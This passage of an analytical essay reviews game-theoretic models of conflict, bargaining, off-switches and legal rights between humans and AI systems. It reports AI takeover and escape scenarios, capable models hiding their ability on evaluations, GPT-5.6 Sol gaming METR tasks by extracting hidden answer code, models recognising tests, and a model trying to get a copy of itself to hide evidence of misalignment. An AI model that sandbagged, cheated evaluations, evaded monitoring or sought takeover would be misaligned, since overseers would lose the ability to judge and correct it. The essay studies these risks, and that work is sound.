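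Suppose instead that a lone attacker can fail, and that whichever side wins gets the remaining 5,000. If the attacker's chance of winning is below 60%, attacking alone is worth less than 3,000, and holding back is better whatever the other side does. Between 60% and 80%, attacking is better if the other side holds back, but a side that expects an attack does better to defend itself than to attack in return. Game theorists call this game chicken. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again only when a lone attacker wins more than 80% of the time. All four assumptions can hold in all three cases.

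Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation could be modeled as chicken or as an assurance game, in which each side wants to attack only if it expects the other to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to resolve. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it isn't evidence that humans and AI systems will face a prisoner's dilemma. They then argue that trade would change the payoffs.

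Real AI models do not always choose the dominant move either. One scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, is a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up their development. But this is only one scenario, and the models were deciding for a fictional defence minister, with no stake of their own.

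### Retaliation and dependence

In the original game, attacking an opponent that holds back is worth 2,000 more than peace. If the opponent could still retaliate, and the attacker expected to lose more than 2,000 as a result, attacking would be worth less than peace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how the threat of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. If retaliation would do an attacker as much harm as the prize is worth, the attacker needs a better than even chance of disarming its opponent. If the harm would be ten times as great, it needs a chance above about 91%. These figures leave out the cost of the strike itself.

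The paper argues that rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence have no such protection, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. Humans and AI systems might have some protection from each other. A misaligned system could hide copies of itself that would act if humans deleted the original, and humans could keep ways of cutting its power that aren't connected to any network. Each side would have to prepare these in advance and make the other believe in them. Revealing hidden copies would be a problem for the system, because humans would then look for them. Human retaliation may also be weak, since Vermeer considers the options against a system that has already spread to be poor.

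Mutual dependence can also make victory less attractive. An AI side may need people to repair data centres, while people may need AI to manage supplies of food and power. Suppose a lone attacker still always wins but is left with only 2,500. Neither side then gains by attacking an opponent that holds back, so peace can last. But mutual attack can persist too, because a side that expects an attack would rather have 1,000 than 0. Each side does better on average by attacking if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is above one-third. If victory is worth only 1,500, that threshold rises to 60%.

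For peace to hold, both sides have to depend on each other. If robots took over the repairs, victory might be worth 4,000 to the AI side and still only 2,500 to humans. The AI side would then do better by attacking, whether or not humans attacked. Humans who understood this would attack too, although they would have preferred peace.

Scholars disagree about whether fear alone can push two sides from peace to war in such a game. The strategist Thomas Schelling suggested that each side's fear of a surprise attack could increase the other's. Fearon notes that Powell has since argued that fear does not escalate this way between rational adversaries.

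### Several AI systems and several human groups

Salib and Goldstein give two reasons for treating AI as a single player in their model. Copies of one system with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker, and the first human-level system might draw investment away from any others. The second reason fails if rival companies build human-level systems within months of each other.

Saklakov conjectures that one AI system with a reason to seize power could destabilise peace for all AI systems. If each of ten systems independently has a 95% chance of having no such reason, the chance that none of them has one is about 60%. A misaligned system might also move against humans early to get ahead of a rival AI. Human groups could add to the danger by competing for control of a system or offering it rewards for loyalty.

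Having more players makes it more likely that somebody wants to attack, but it also makes a decisive first strike harder and reduces what most attackers can expect to win. A system that disabled its own developer would still face other companies, governments and perhaps AI systems that did not want it in control. In the version of the game where attacks can fail, its chance of winning would have to stay above 60% for a lone attack to be better than peace. A company that shuts down one system also gains less if others remain.

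Mohseni finds that an AI system's dependence on a group of people keeps that group better off only if nobody can undercut the group. If ten firms can supply electricity, one firm's threat to cut off a misaligned system achieves little, because the system can buy from another. The only maker of an essential chip has more leverage but may use it only for its own benefit. Competition among AI systems can also be harmful, because a misaligned variant keeps resources that an aligned one would give to humans. Under some conditions in Mohseni's model, misaligned variants take over.

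### Peace when the AI system would lose by fighting

Saklakov also analyses a game between one AI system and a single human authority. Humans either trust the system or try to shut it down first, and the system either cooperates or fights. If the system expects to gain more from a takeover than from cooperating, it will attack humans who trust it. Humans who know this will try to shut it down, and a system that expects them to will fight. Peace can be an equilibrium only if the system would do worse by fighting than by cooperating.

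Saklakov also rules out peace when the system is exactly indifferent between attacking and not attacking. This claim is too strong under the usual definition of equilibrium, because an indifferent system gains nothing by switching to an attack. Still, humans would have little reason to rely on it not to attack.

Peace is not guaranteed even if the system would lose by fighting. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium because each side does better to fight if it expects the other to. Saklakov's result assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's incentives, knows that the other knows its own, and so on.

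Humans who fear being attacked first may attack an AI system that would never have attacked them. Suppose humans get a payoff of 1 from trusting a cooperative system, 0.6 from shutting it down, and 0.3 from trying to shut down a system that fights. If they trust a system that fights, it takes over and they get 0. They should then try to shut the system down if they think it is more than 57% likely to fight. If a takeover is worth -9 to them instead of 0, that threshold falls to just over 4%.

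Humans who act on suspicion can also give the system a reason to fight that it didn't have before. Saklakov holds the system's incentive fixed but notes that it could rise if the system expected an imminent attack. In the earlier formula for a single system's choice, if β = 0.99, h = 0.01 and the cost of takeover is 60, complying is worth about 50 and takeover 39, so the system complies. If nervous humans raise h, the risk of shutdown per period, to 0.02, complying is worth about 34, and the system does better by taking over.

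Common knowledge would be hard to establish. Good behaviour is weak evidence because a system threatened with deletion may only be pretending to cooperate, as *Against Coercion* (2026) also argues. Saklakov adds that checking a system's incentives requires solving its planning problem, which can be computationally intractable. That result concerns the hardest cases, and developers may be able to check simpler systems or rule out certain kinds of attack. AI systems have a similar difficulty with humans, because developers test them with invented threats and the systems may not know which threats are real.

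### Why a conflict might not stay limited

Two sides that have started fighting may still both prefer to limit the damage. Goldstein models this as another assurance game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side escalates to total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a side should fight a limited war if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

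Schelling argued that opponents often settle on limits without negotiating, by stopping at a line that is obvious to both. For instance, people who try to pick the same positive number without talking to each other tend to choose 1. In war, the line might be a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Such limits work better when each side can respond to a breach by doing the same. A government may spare enemy cities partly because it wants the enemy to spare its own.

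Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would lack many of these shared limits. There may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. AI systems may hold no territory, and their data centres may be in human cities, where an attack on them would kill many people. The usual distinctions between weapons may also matter less, since a biological weapon that kills people may not harm software. The two sides would also have no earlier wars from which to learn which limits the other would respect.

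The contrast may be overstated. Data centres and power stations have locations, and an AI side that needs them has something to lose. Goldstein suggests creating limits deliberately, for instance by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster. Language models also learn from human writing, including much about the laws and customs of war, so they may recognise many of the same limits as people.

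In the game Goldstein describes, promises of restraint would help only if something made them believable. A side planning total war gets 0.3 if its opponent holds back and 0.1 if it doesn't, so even that side has an incentive to promise restraint. Fearon doubts that two states would fail to coordinate in an assurance game, because communication should solve the problem, but that is too optimistic for this game.

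Goldstein's argument also fits poorly with the game he and Salib designed, in which every attack aims at permanent defeat. If that assumption is right, obvious limits would not restrain either side. The lack of such limits matters more in conflicts that begin small, such as a company's attempt to retrain one system or a cyberattack meant only to delay a shutdown.

The prospect of uncontrolled escalation could also discourage both sides from starting a conflict, because they would expect a larger d if they thought any fight would become total. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the first-strike advantage needed to rule out a stable deal from 0.125 to about 0.33. But this restrains only a side that expects escalation. A company that thinks it is carrying out a routine shutdown, or an AI system confident of a quick victory, would still expect a small d.

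## How fast AI power is growing, and whether either side can measure it

Anyone who wants a value for s, the expected rise in the AI side's chance of winning a conflict, has to infer it from tests of what AI systems can do on set tasks, because nobody measures s itself. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift: AI systems improve steadily as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they increasingly help to build their successors. His evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. AI capability has grown a great deal since then, but it is much harder to tell how far power has grown with it.

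### Steady growth

The first reason rests on scaling laws, under which a language model's errors in predicting text fall by a predictable amount each time its developer multiplies the data or computing power used in training. Because these laws only cover text prediction, they give little idea of what a model can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks something closer to useful work, a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that METR expects the model to complete successfully half the time.

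According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 in METR's data as of October 2026 (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days), which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and on this trend the best models would pass that point about two months later.

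METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
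| Counts it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion was probably right, but an evaluator who relies on the trend will be slow to notice a break in it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

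### Sudden gains

Goldstein's second reason is that models trained with more computing power have sometimes been able to do tasks that earlier models could not do at all. METR's time-horizon tasks may no longer show such a jump clearly, because a sudden gain above 16 hours would be hard to tell from measurement error. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, on the same day that it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

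If the AI side's chance of winning normally rises by 0.2 a year, six months of progress arriving at once would add only 0.1, well short of the 0.25 that would make patient humans attack at d = 0.2. But a jump in an ability that matters a lot in a conflict, such as hacking, could add much more.

It is also hard to say whether any gain is large or small. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each extra point stands for the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree does on a thermometer. The size of a rise in a benchmark score therefore doesn't reliably show how much ability has grown, and a smooth trend in scores doesn't rule out a sudden jump in power.

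### AI systems that speed up AI research

The evidence for Goldstein's third reason has changed the most. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

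The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by naive extrapolation, fully self-sustaining improvement is less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

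Figures on code output also suggest a large effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. Overall progress would speed up by less if computing power for experiments also limits it.

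Forecasts of when AI systems will do nearly all AI research and development differ widely. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple model that predicted 99% automation in about 2032, years later than Mowshowitz's extrapolation would suggest. Kwa's forecast came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz says led many people to expect faster progress.

If power grew in step with capability, a doubling in the pace of progress could change what humans should do. In the earlier example, humans who gave next year 0.9 times the weight of this year would attack if the AI side's chance of winning was going to rise from 0.1 to 0.5 in less than about 3.4 years. Doubling the pace would shorten a five-year rise to two and a half years, which is below that threshold.

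Measuring the acceleration is difficult even with good access. METR (2026) got an unreliable result in an experiment on how much AI tools speed up software developers, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its assessment, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

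People outside the company also see less than people inside it. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A government deciding whether to order a halt might have older or vaguer figures than the company does.

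### Why a benchmark score is not a chance of winning

None of these figures is a value of p. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. AI agents do worse on messier work. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' code that passed one benchmark's tests. A conflict would be far messier still, because an opponent would be trying to make the AI side fail.

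Goldstein says there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct answers into a percentage chance of victory. Suppose time horizons grow sevenfold in a year, which is nearly three doublings. If each doubling adds 0.05 to p, then s for the year is about 0.14, too little to make patient humans attack at d = 0.2 if they set the terms. But greater ability might add nothing to p until AI systems can keep a data centre running without people, and then add 0.4 at once. We cannot tell from time-horizon data which is closer to the truth.

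An AI system's power also depends on what it can access. If a company gives a model the credentials to manage its data centres, the model's chance of winning a conflict goes up, but its test scores stay the same. In its report on AI agents inside four leading companies, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Starting one depends largely on skill, but to keep it going against determined opposition, the agents would also need computers that humans could not find or switch off.

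Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This money belongs to the companies, which spend much of it on computing power. It strengthens the AI side only to the extent that AI systems gain control of what it buys, and the companies could also spend it on better security.

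Physical reach may be the hardest part to replace. In Mohseni's model, an AI side that doesn't care about humans will give them a share only because it needs their help to stay productive. If it can keep 70% of its output without them, it will give them at most 30% of the resources, whether it is ten times or a thousand times as capable as today's systems. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on humans for labour, chips and power. This would probably be a better guide to p than any benchmark, though it would not measure how well humans can defend themselves.

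### How much disagreement a deal can survive

Poor measurement makes conflict more likely if the two sides reach different estimates. Let p₁ be the AI side's estimate of its own chance of winning and p₂ the humans' estimate of that same chance. The AI side will refuse any share below p₁(1−d), and humans will refuse any share below (1−p₂)(1−d). If these add up to more than 1, no division satisfies both sides. That happens when

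p₁ − p₂ > d/(1−d).

At d = 0.2, the limit is 25 percentage points. Suppose the AI side thinks it has a 50% chance of winning and humans think its chance is 20%. The AI side wants at least 40% of the stake and humans want at least 64%, which adds up to more than the whole stake, so there is no deal. At d = 0.05, the limit is only about 5 points, so two sides that expect conflict to destroy little of the stake must agree closely on each side's chance of winning if they are to reach a deal.

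Goldstein states this condition incorrectly. He compares the AI side's minimum with 1 − p(1−d), calculated from the humans' estimate of p. If both sides agree that p = 0.9, and d = 0.2, there is a bargaining range from 0.72 to 0.92, but his version would rule out a deal. The mistake doesn't affect his main point that a large enough disagreement leaves no bargain that both sides prefer to war.

The direction of the disagreement matters. If each side thinks the other is stronger than the other believes itself to be, the range gets wider. A disagreement in the dangerous direction adds to the effect of a power shift, because humans who wait will later have to offer what the AI side thinks it could win. Patient humans who set the terms, and know the AI side's estimate, will attack if

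s + (p₁ − p₂) > d/(1−d).

At d = 0.2, neither an expected rise of 0.15 nor a disagreement of 0.15 would exceed the limit alone, but the two together would.

Conflict can also follow if only one side is uncertain, even if neither is overconfident. Suppose humans think the AI side's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the AI side knows which, and d = 0.2. Humans could offer 0.4, which the AI side would accept whether weak or strong, and keep 0.6. If they offer only 0.08, a weak AI side accepts and humans keep 0.92, while a strong one fights and humans can expect 0.4. The low offer is worth 0.66 to humans on average, so they make it, and conflict breaks out half the time. They would offer 0.4 only if they thought the AI side was at least 62% likely to be strong.

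### Why the estimates would differ

Many of Goldstein's reasons for expecting the two sides to disagree about p are reasons why p is hard to estimate. Humans and AI systems might fight over information and networks, with weapons that affect people and machines very differently, and AI systems would make decisions much faster than people. Even developers have little insight into how their AI systems will pursue goals, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new settings. But if both sides found the odds equally hard to judge, they might still arrive at similar guesses.

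Goldstein accepts this and gives further reasons why the guesses would differ. One is that AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people. This seems the weakest reason, at least for language models, which learn from human writing and can read the same forecasts and evaluations as people. Differences in information probably matter more. An AI system may know of security flaws that its developer has missed, while the developer may have monitoring that the system doesn't know about.

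Human overconfidence is a more serious problem. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so in effect to put their own chance of victory at 100%. At d = 0.2, such people would never offer the AI side more than 20% of the stake. No deal would then be possible if the AI side thought it had more than a 25% chance of winning.

Each side also has reason to mislead the other, and Goldstein thinks bluffing may work better than usual because AI capabilities are so uncertain. An AI system gains by appearing strong if it wants better terms, but by appearing weak if it expects humans to halt development once it looks strong. To interpret a poor test result, humans therefore need to know whether the system is more concerned with getting better terms or avoiding a halt.

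### Why capable systems might hide their ability

Mohseni analyses the second case as a game. A highly capable AI system can take an evaluation honestly or hide its ability at some loss to itself, and evaluators detect the concealment with some probability. Humans see the result and decide whether to halt or continue. They would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, because the expected harm from misaligned systems outweighs the expected benefit from aligned ones. Highly capable systems are rare enough that humans continue after a low score.

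An honest, capable system can then be sure that humans will halt it. It does better by hiding its capability if the value it places on continuing, multiplied by the chance that evaluators miss the concealment, exceeds what it loses by hiding. If it loses a tenth of that value by hiding, honesty is the better choice only if evaluators catch more than 90% of attempts to hide.

An aligned system has the same incentive to hide its ability. It may have even more reason to, because it also values the good it could do if humans let it continue. In Mohseni's equilibrium, capable systems of every kind hide their ability, so catching one doing so is no evidence that it is misaligned.

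Humans can lose a lot when AI systems hide their capabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that continuing is worth 1 to humans with a weak system, 2 with a capable aligned one and −8 with a capable misaligned one. One system in five is highly capable, half of those are misaligned, and evaluators catch 40% of concealment. Humans would get 0.8 on average if the tests were honest, but they get only 0.44 with concealment. If more than about 36% of systems were highly capable, humans could no longer safely continue after a low score, and the game would have no equilibrium in which every player follows a fixed rule.

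The result depends on what "aligned" means. In Mohseni's game, an aligned system gives weight to human welfare but places no special value on honesty, and hiding reduces its payoff by as much as it reduces a misaligned system's. But developers also try to train models to be honest. If an aligned system would rather accept a halt than deceive its evaluators, concealment would be evidence of misalignment after all. Mohseni's advice not to base the decision to halt on capability alone still seems sound, because developers cannot yet be sure which kind of system they have.

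Concealment also makes a later agreement harder. An AI side with a true 0.4 chance of winning might avoid a halt by persuading humans that its chance is 0.1. The two sides' estimates would then differ by 0.3, which is too much for a deal at d = 0.2 unless the AI side can later convince humans that it was stronger than it looked.

### What current models do in tests

Mohseni notes that researchers can already get language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. This shows only that models can do it. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI-assisted review of the model's reasoning suggested that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

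The clearest distortion in recent results makes models look more capable than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. Metavert reports that, on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. These models seem to be trying to get high scores. This is not strong evidence against Mohseni's result, because companies currently release capable models and don't halt them for scoring well. Models would have an incentive to look weak once a high score was likely to lead to a halt.

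Models are also getting better at recognising tests. METR's *Notes* describe work in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. In its own tests, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

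A model that can distinguish tests of its behaviour from tests of its ability could behave well in the first and choose its score in the second, though recognising a test does not show that it intends to do either. The same skill could help an AI system judge its chances in a conflict. For example, if it can distinguish a staged security flaw from a real one, it can better predict what would happen if it tried to escape.

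This makes good results harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had detected and reported them and so might also detect something worse. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says outside evaluators cannot rule out such evasion with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

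METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on its capabilities, not its alignment. METR thinks current models' limited capabilities are a more important check on catastrophic loss of control than their alignment, but it expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve.

In the bargaining model's terms, this reassurance depends more on a low p than on knowledge of the models' goals. Evaluators will have to judge whether p is still low for each new generation of models, using the same capability measurements that Kinniment and colleagues found were becoming harder to make.

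## Property, off-switches and self-improvement as concessions that shift power

An AI system that feared a preventive attack could try to reassure humans by giving up some of its future strength. States have sometimes done something similar. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory might let its rivals make gains too, which reduced their reason to attack it. But such a concession also strengthens the receiver, who can then demand more.

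Finland faced this problem in 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Fearon argues that such disputes are hard to settle because the side that receives the concession cannot commit itself not to use its new advantage.

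Powell traces these conflicts to the same mechanism as preventive war, a large and rapid shift in power. Here, though, one side can prevent the shift by refusing the concession. In Fearon's 1996 model, a side gives up much less at a time if the concession also affects its odds of winning a later war, only a tenth as much at β = 0.9.

### Off-switches and self-improvement

Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to have two disputes over concessions that shift power. Humans will want powerful systems to have an off-switch, which a misaligned system will resist. If it accepts the switch, humans can use the threat of shutdown to get whatever else they want. Letting a system improve itself would instead shift power toward the system. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power.

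However, a limited shift in power could be the compromise. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning is 0.4 today, and will rise to 0.8 without an off-switch or fall to 0.1 with a fully reliable one. With d = 0.2, fighting now is worth 0.48 to humans and 0.32 to the AI side. Suppose also that humans are patient and set the terms. Without a switch, humans will end up with 0.36, so they would rather fight. With a fully reliable switch, the AI side will end up with 0.08, so it would rather fight. But a weaker switch that left the AI side with a chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.65 would give each side at least as much as fighting now.

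Such a switch might cover only some of the computers the AI side uses, or work only if several independent bodies agreed to use it. The hard part is getting its strength right, because nobody can measure p to within a few points, and a switch that works well today may stop working altogether once a system finds a way around it. Fearon's gradual concessions keep the peace only if small changes in what each side holds cause small changes in p.

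Humans could in principle allow AI systems some self-improvement while strengthening their own defences to match. Salib and Goldstein would not make self-improvement a right, because humans who expected an AI system to become much more powerful suddenly would have little reason to respect its other rights. They would also deny AI systems a right to copy themselves without oversight, since copies could soon outnumber people.

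### Why a bare right not to be shut down fails

A misaligned system has most reason to fear being shut down. A legal right not to be shut down might not be enough to keep the peace, even with a right not to have its goals changed without its consent, because humans could still make the system work for them all the time. Salib and Goldstein call this "exploiting" the system, and compare it with ignoring the system and letting it pursue its own goals.

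| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI side attacks | 1,000 each | AI side 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI side obeys | AI side 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

With these payoffs, humans exploit the system and the system obeys, because it gets 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by attacking. Humans are safe only while they exploit the system. If they left it alone, it would attack, because it would get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

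The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose attacks destroy more, so a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans now have to leave the system more than 1,000 to keep it from attacking, so they keep less than 3,000. They would do better to ignore the system, and then it would attack.

Even if the payoffs favored peace, the system might not believe that the right would last. Any protection the right gives the system is a loss to humans, so they always have a reason to repeal it, and a stronger one if they expect the system to grow more powerful. A system that expects repeal is back in the original game, where both sides attack. Threatening it with legal penalties would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

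### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that corporations already have, which are the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A system might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. This trade requires all three rights. Without contracts, the buyer could take the vaccine and refuse to pay. Without property, the system's developer or a government could take the payment. And if the system could not sue for harm, people would be free to destroy it, so their offers would be more like threats.

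In one example of a single sale, each side gets a payoff of 1 if there is no deal and 3 if both keep their word. Without courts, a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0, so neither side is willing to trade. If the victim can sue, the cheater gets only 2, less than it would get by keeping its word. A court could enforce payment for a vaccine, though not a treaty between humans and AI systems.

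A gain of 3 is tiny beside the 5,000 that a lone attacker can win, but the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore arrive at this game:

| | AI side attacks | AI side trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI side 0 |
| Humans trade | Humans 0, AI side 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

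Peace is now an equilibrium, since neither side gains by attacking a partner that wants to trade. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but Salib and Goldstein think the much larger payoff from trade should lead both sides to choose peace. The risk of attack that a side should tolerate depends heavily on the size of that payoff. If trade is worth 5,001, a side should attack when it sees more than about a 0.1% chance that the other will. The threshold rises to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to 83% if it is worth 10,000.

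The figure of 1,667 trades understates how hard it is to keep the peace. It comes from counting 5,000 as the attacker's total payoff for the whole game, as if attacking cancelled its earnings from earlier trades. But an attacker could keep those earnings, so only the prospect of future trade can restrain it.

The figure also doesn't account for impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but sometimes no number is enough. If each trade counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, each trade has to count for more than 0.9994 times as much as the one before. This is easier to meet if trade is frequent. If gains a year away count for 0.9 times as much as gains now, about 176 trades a year would be enough.

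Trade must also have no known end. If both sides know which trade will be the last, each would rather attack than complete it for a gain of 3. Knowing this, each would want to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every trade back to the first. Salib and Goldstein accept this and assume that the series is indefinite. But a developer that announces a system's retirement date gives the series a known end, and AIs that expect to stop needing people may foresee one too.

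Patience can also make a deal harder to reach. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon points out that states must agree on a deal before they can enforce it. A long future makes a deal easier to enforce but gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms.

The evidence on whether trade between people promotes peace is fairly encouraging. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But these groups did not expect to overpower their trading partners within a few years.

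### What people could still sell

Trade can continue only if humans have something to offer. Once AI systems have bought the resources they want, humans will mostly have their work to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that this work could stay valuable because of comparative advantage, even if AI systems became better at everything.

They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant, Betty, $300 to do it, although Betty takes twice as long. An AI system that is short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, since people do not need chips to live. If it were short of energy, it would do better to maintain the servers itself and keep the energy that people would have used.

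Comparative advantage can show that a powerful AI system benefits from trade, but peace requires that it gain more from trade than it expects to gain by attacking. If Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, she has a good reason to hire her, but the $200 would not stop her from taking Betty's savings if she could do so safely.

### Rights that only postpone a conflict

Trade also makes AI systems richer, and they could spend the money on computing power, research, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein raise this objection themselves. Suppose an AI system has moderate power, so it could win or lose a conflict. Without rights, it attacks soon, and humans might win and then decide not to build another system like it. With rights, it trades peacefully until it is overwhelmingly powerful and then attacks, when humans have no chance of winning or of learning from the experience.

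They think rights would make matters worse only if the system starts with moderate power, can use its rights to become significantly stronger, and becomes so strong that it neither risks serious losses by attacking nor gains anything from trade. They argue that rights would make little difference for weaker systems, because humans could still control them, and would come too late to matter for overwhelmingly strong ones.

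They mainly reply that, in their model, a system with moderate power and no rights is practically certain to end up in conflict with humans, so giving it rights can at worst delay the conflict. They also think few systems would meet the last condition, because a system would have to win so quickly and with so little loss that humans had no time even to destroy the resources it wanted.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely each conflict is and how likely the AI side is to win it. Suppose the AI side would win an immediate conflict with probability 0.3 and a later one with probability 0.9. If conflict is certain without rights, granting them lowers the chance of an AI takeover as long as the later conflict is less than one-third likely. If there is only an even chance of conflict without rights, the later conflict has to be less than one-sixth likely. The assumption that conflict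 is certain without rights comes from treating the original game as a prisoner's dilemma, which is doubtful.

The last condition is also stricter than it should be. Salib and Goldstein say elsewhere in the article that the choice depends on whether a system expects more from attacking than from continuing to cooperate. It can expect more from attacking while it still has something to lose. Suppose trade enlarges the stake from 1 to 1.2 and the AI side owns half of it, or 0.6. If it has a 0.9 chance of winning and d = 0.2, attacking is worth 0.72 to it, even after counting the lost gains from trade and the 10% risk of losing everything. Humans could keep the peace by giving the AI side more than it owns, but secure property rights are meant to prevent such transfers.

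In Fearon's 1996 model, repeated transfers tend to settle at a roughly even division if extra resources improve a side's odds of winning only a little. If they improve the odds a lot, the side that starts out weaker loses almost everything. In his simplest version, the threshold between these outcomes is a one-point gain in the percentage chance of winning for each additional percentage point of resources. An AI side that could turn money directly into more copies of itself might well be above that threshold.

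### Duties and timing

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to make rights conditional on duties. An AI system that owns property and expects to keep trading has something to lose, so courts can fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business. The law could forbid it from increasing its own abilities without human oversight, buying weapons or political influence, or getting better at tasks that humans still do best. It could also require the system to report how it uses its computing power and to give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

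Penalties would have to reflect how much an offence helped the system escape control, because the offence might not have harmed anyone yet. A court can take at most everything the system owns and all its future trade. If breaking the rules improves the system's chance of winning a conflict by enough to outweigh that loss, no penalty will deter it, so regulators would have to catch violations while the system was still fairly weak.

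As AI systems grow stronger, humans could also ensure that these systems have more to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off-switch need not be perfect to do this, which fits the earlier example of a deliberately weak switch. They also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose. This would badly hurt the AI side, while people could manage with ordinary computers.

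They think humans should grant rights before any system reaches moderate power. Since it will be hard to tell when a system is about to do so, they would rather be too early than too late. But a system must at least be able to use its rights to its own benefit, and some current ones bargain badly. They cite a report of a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

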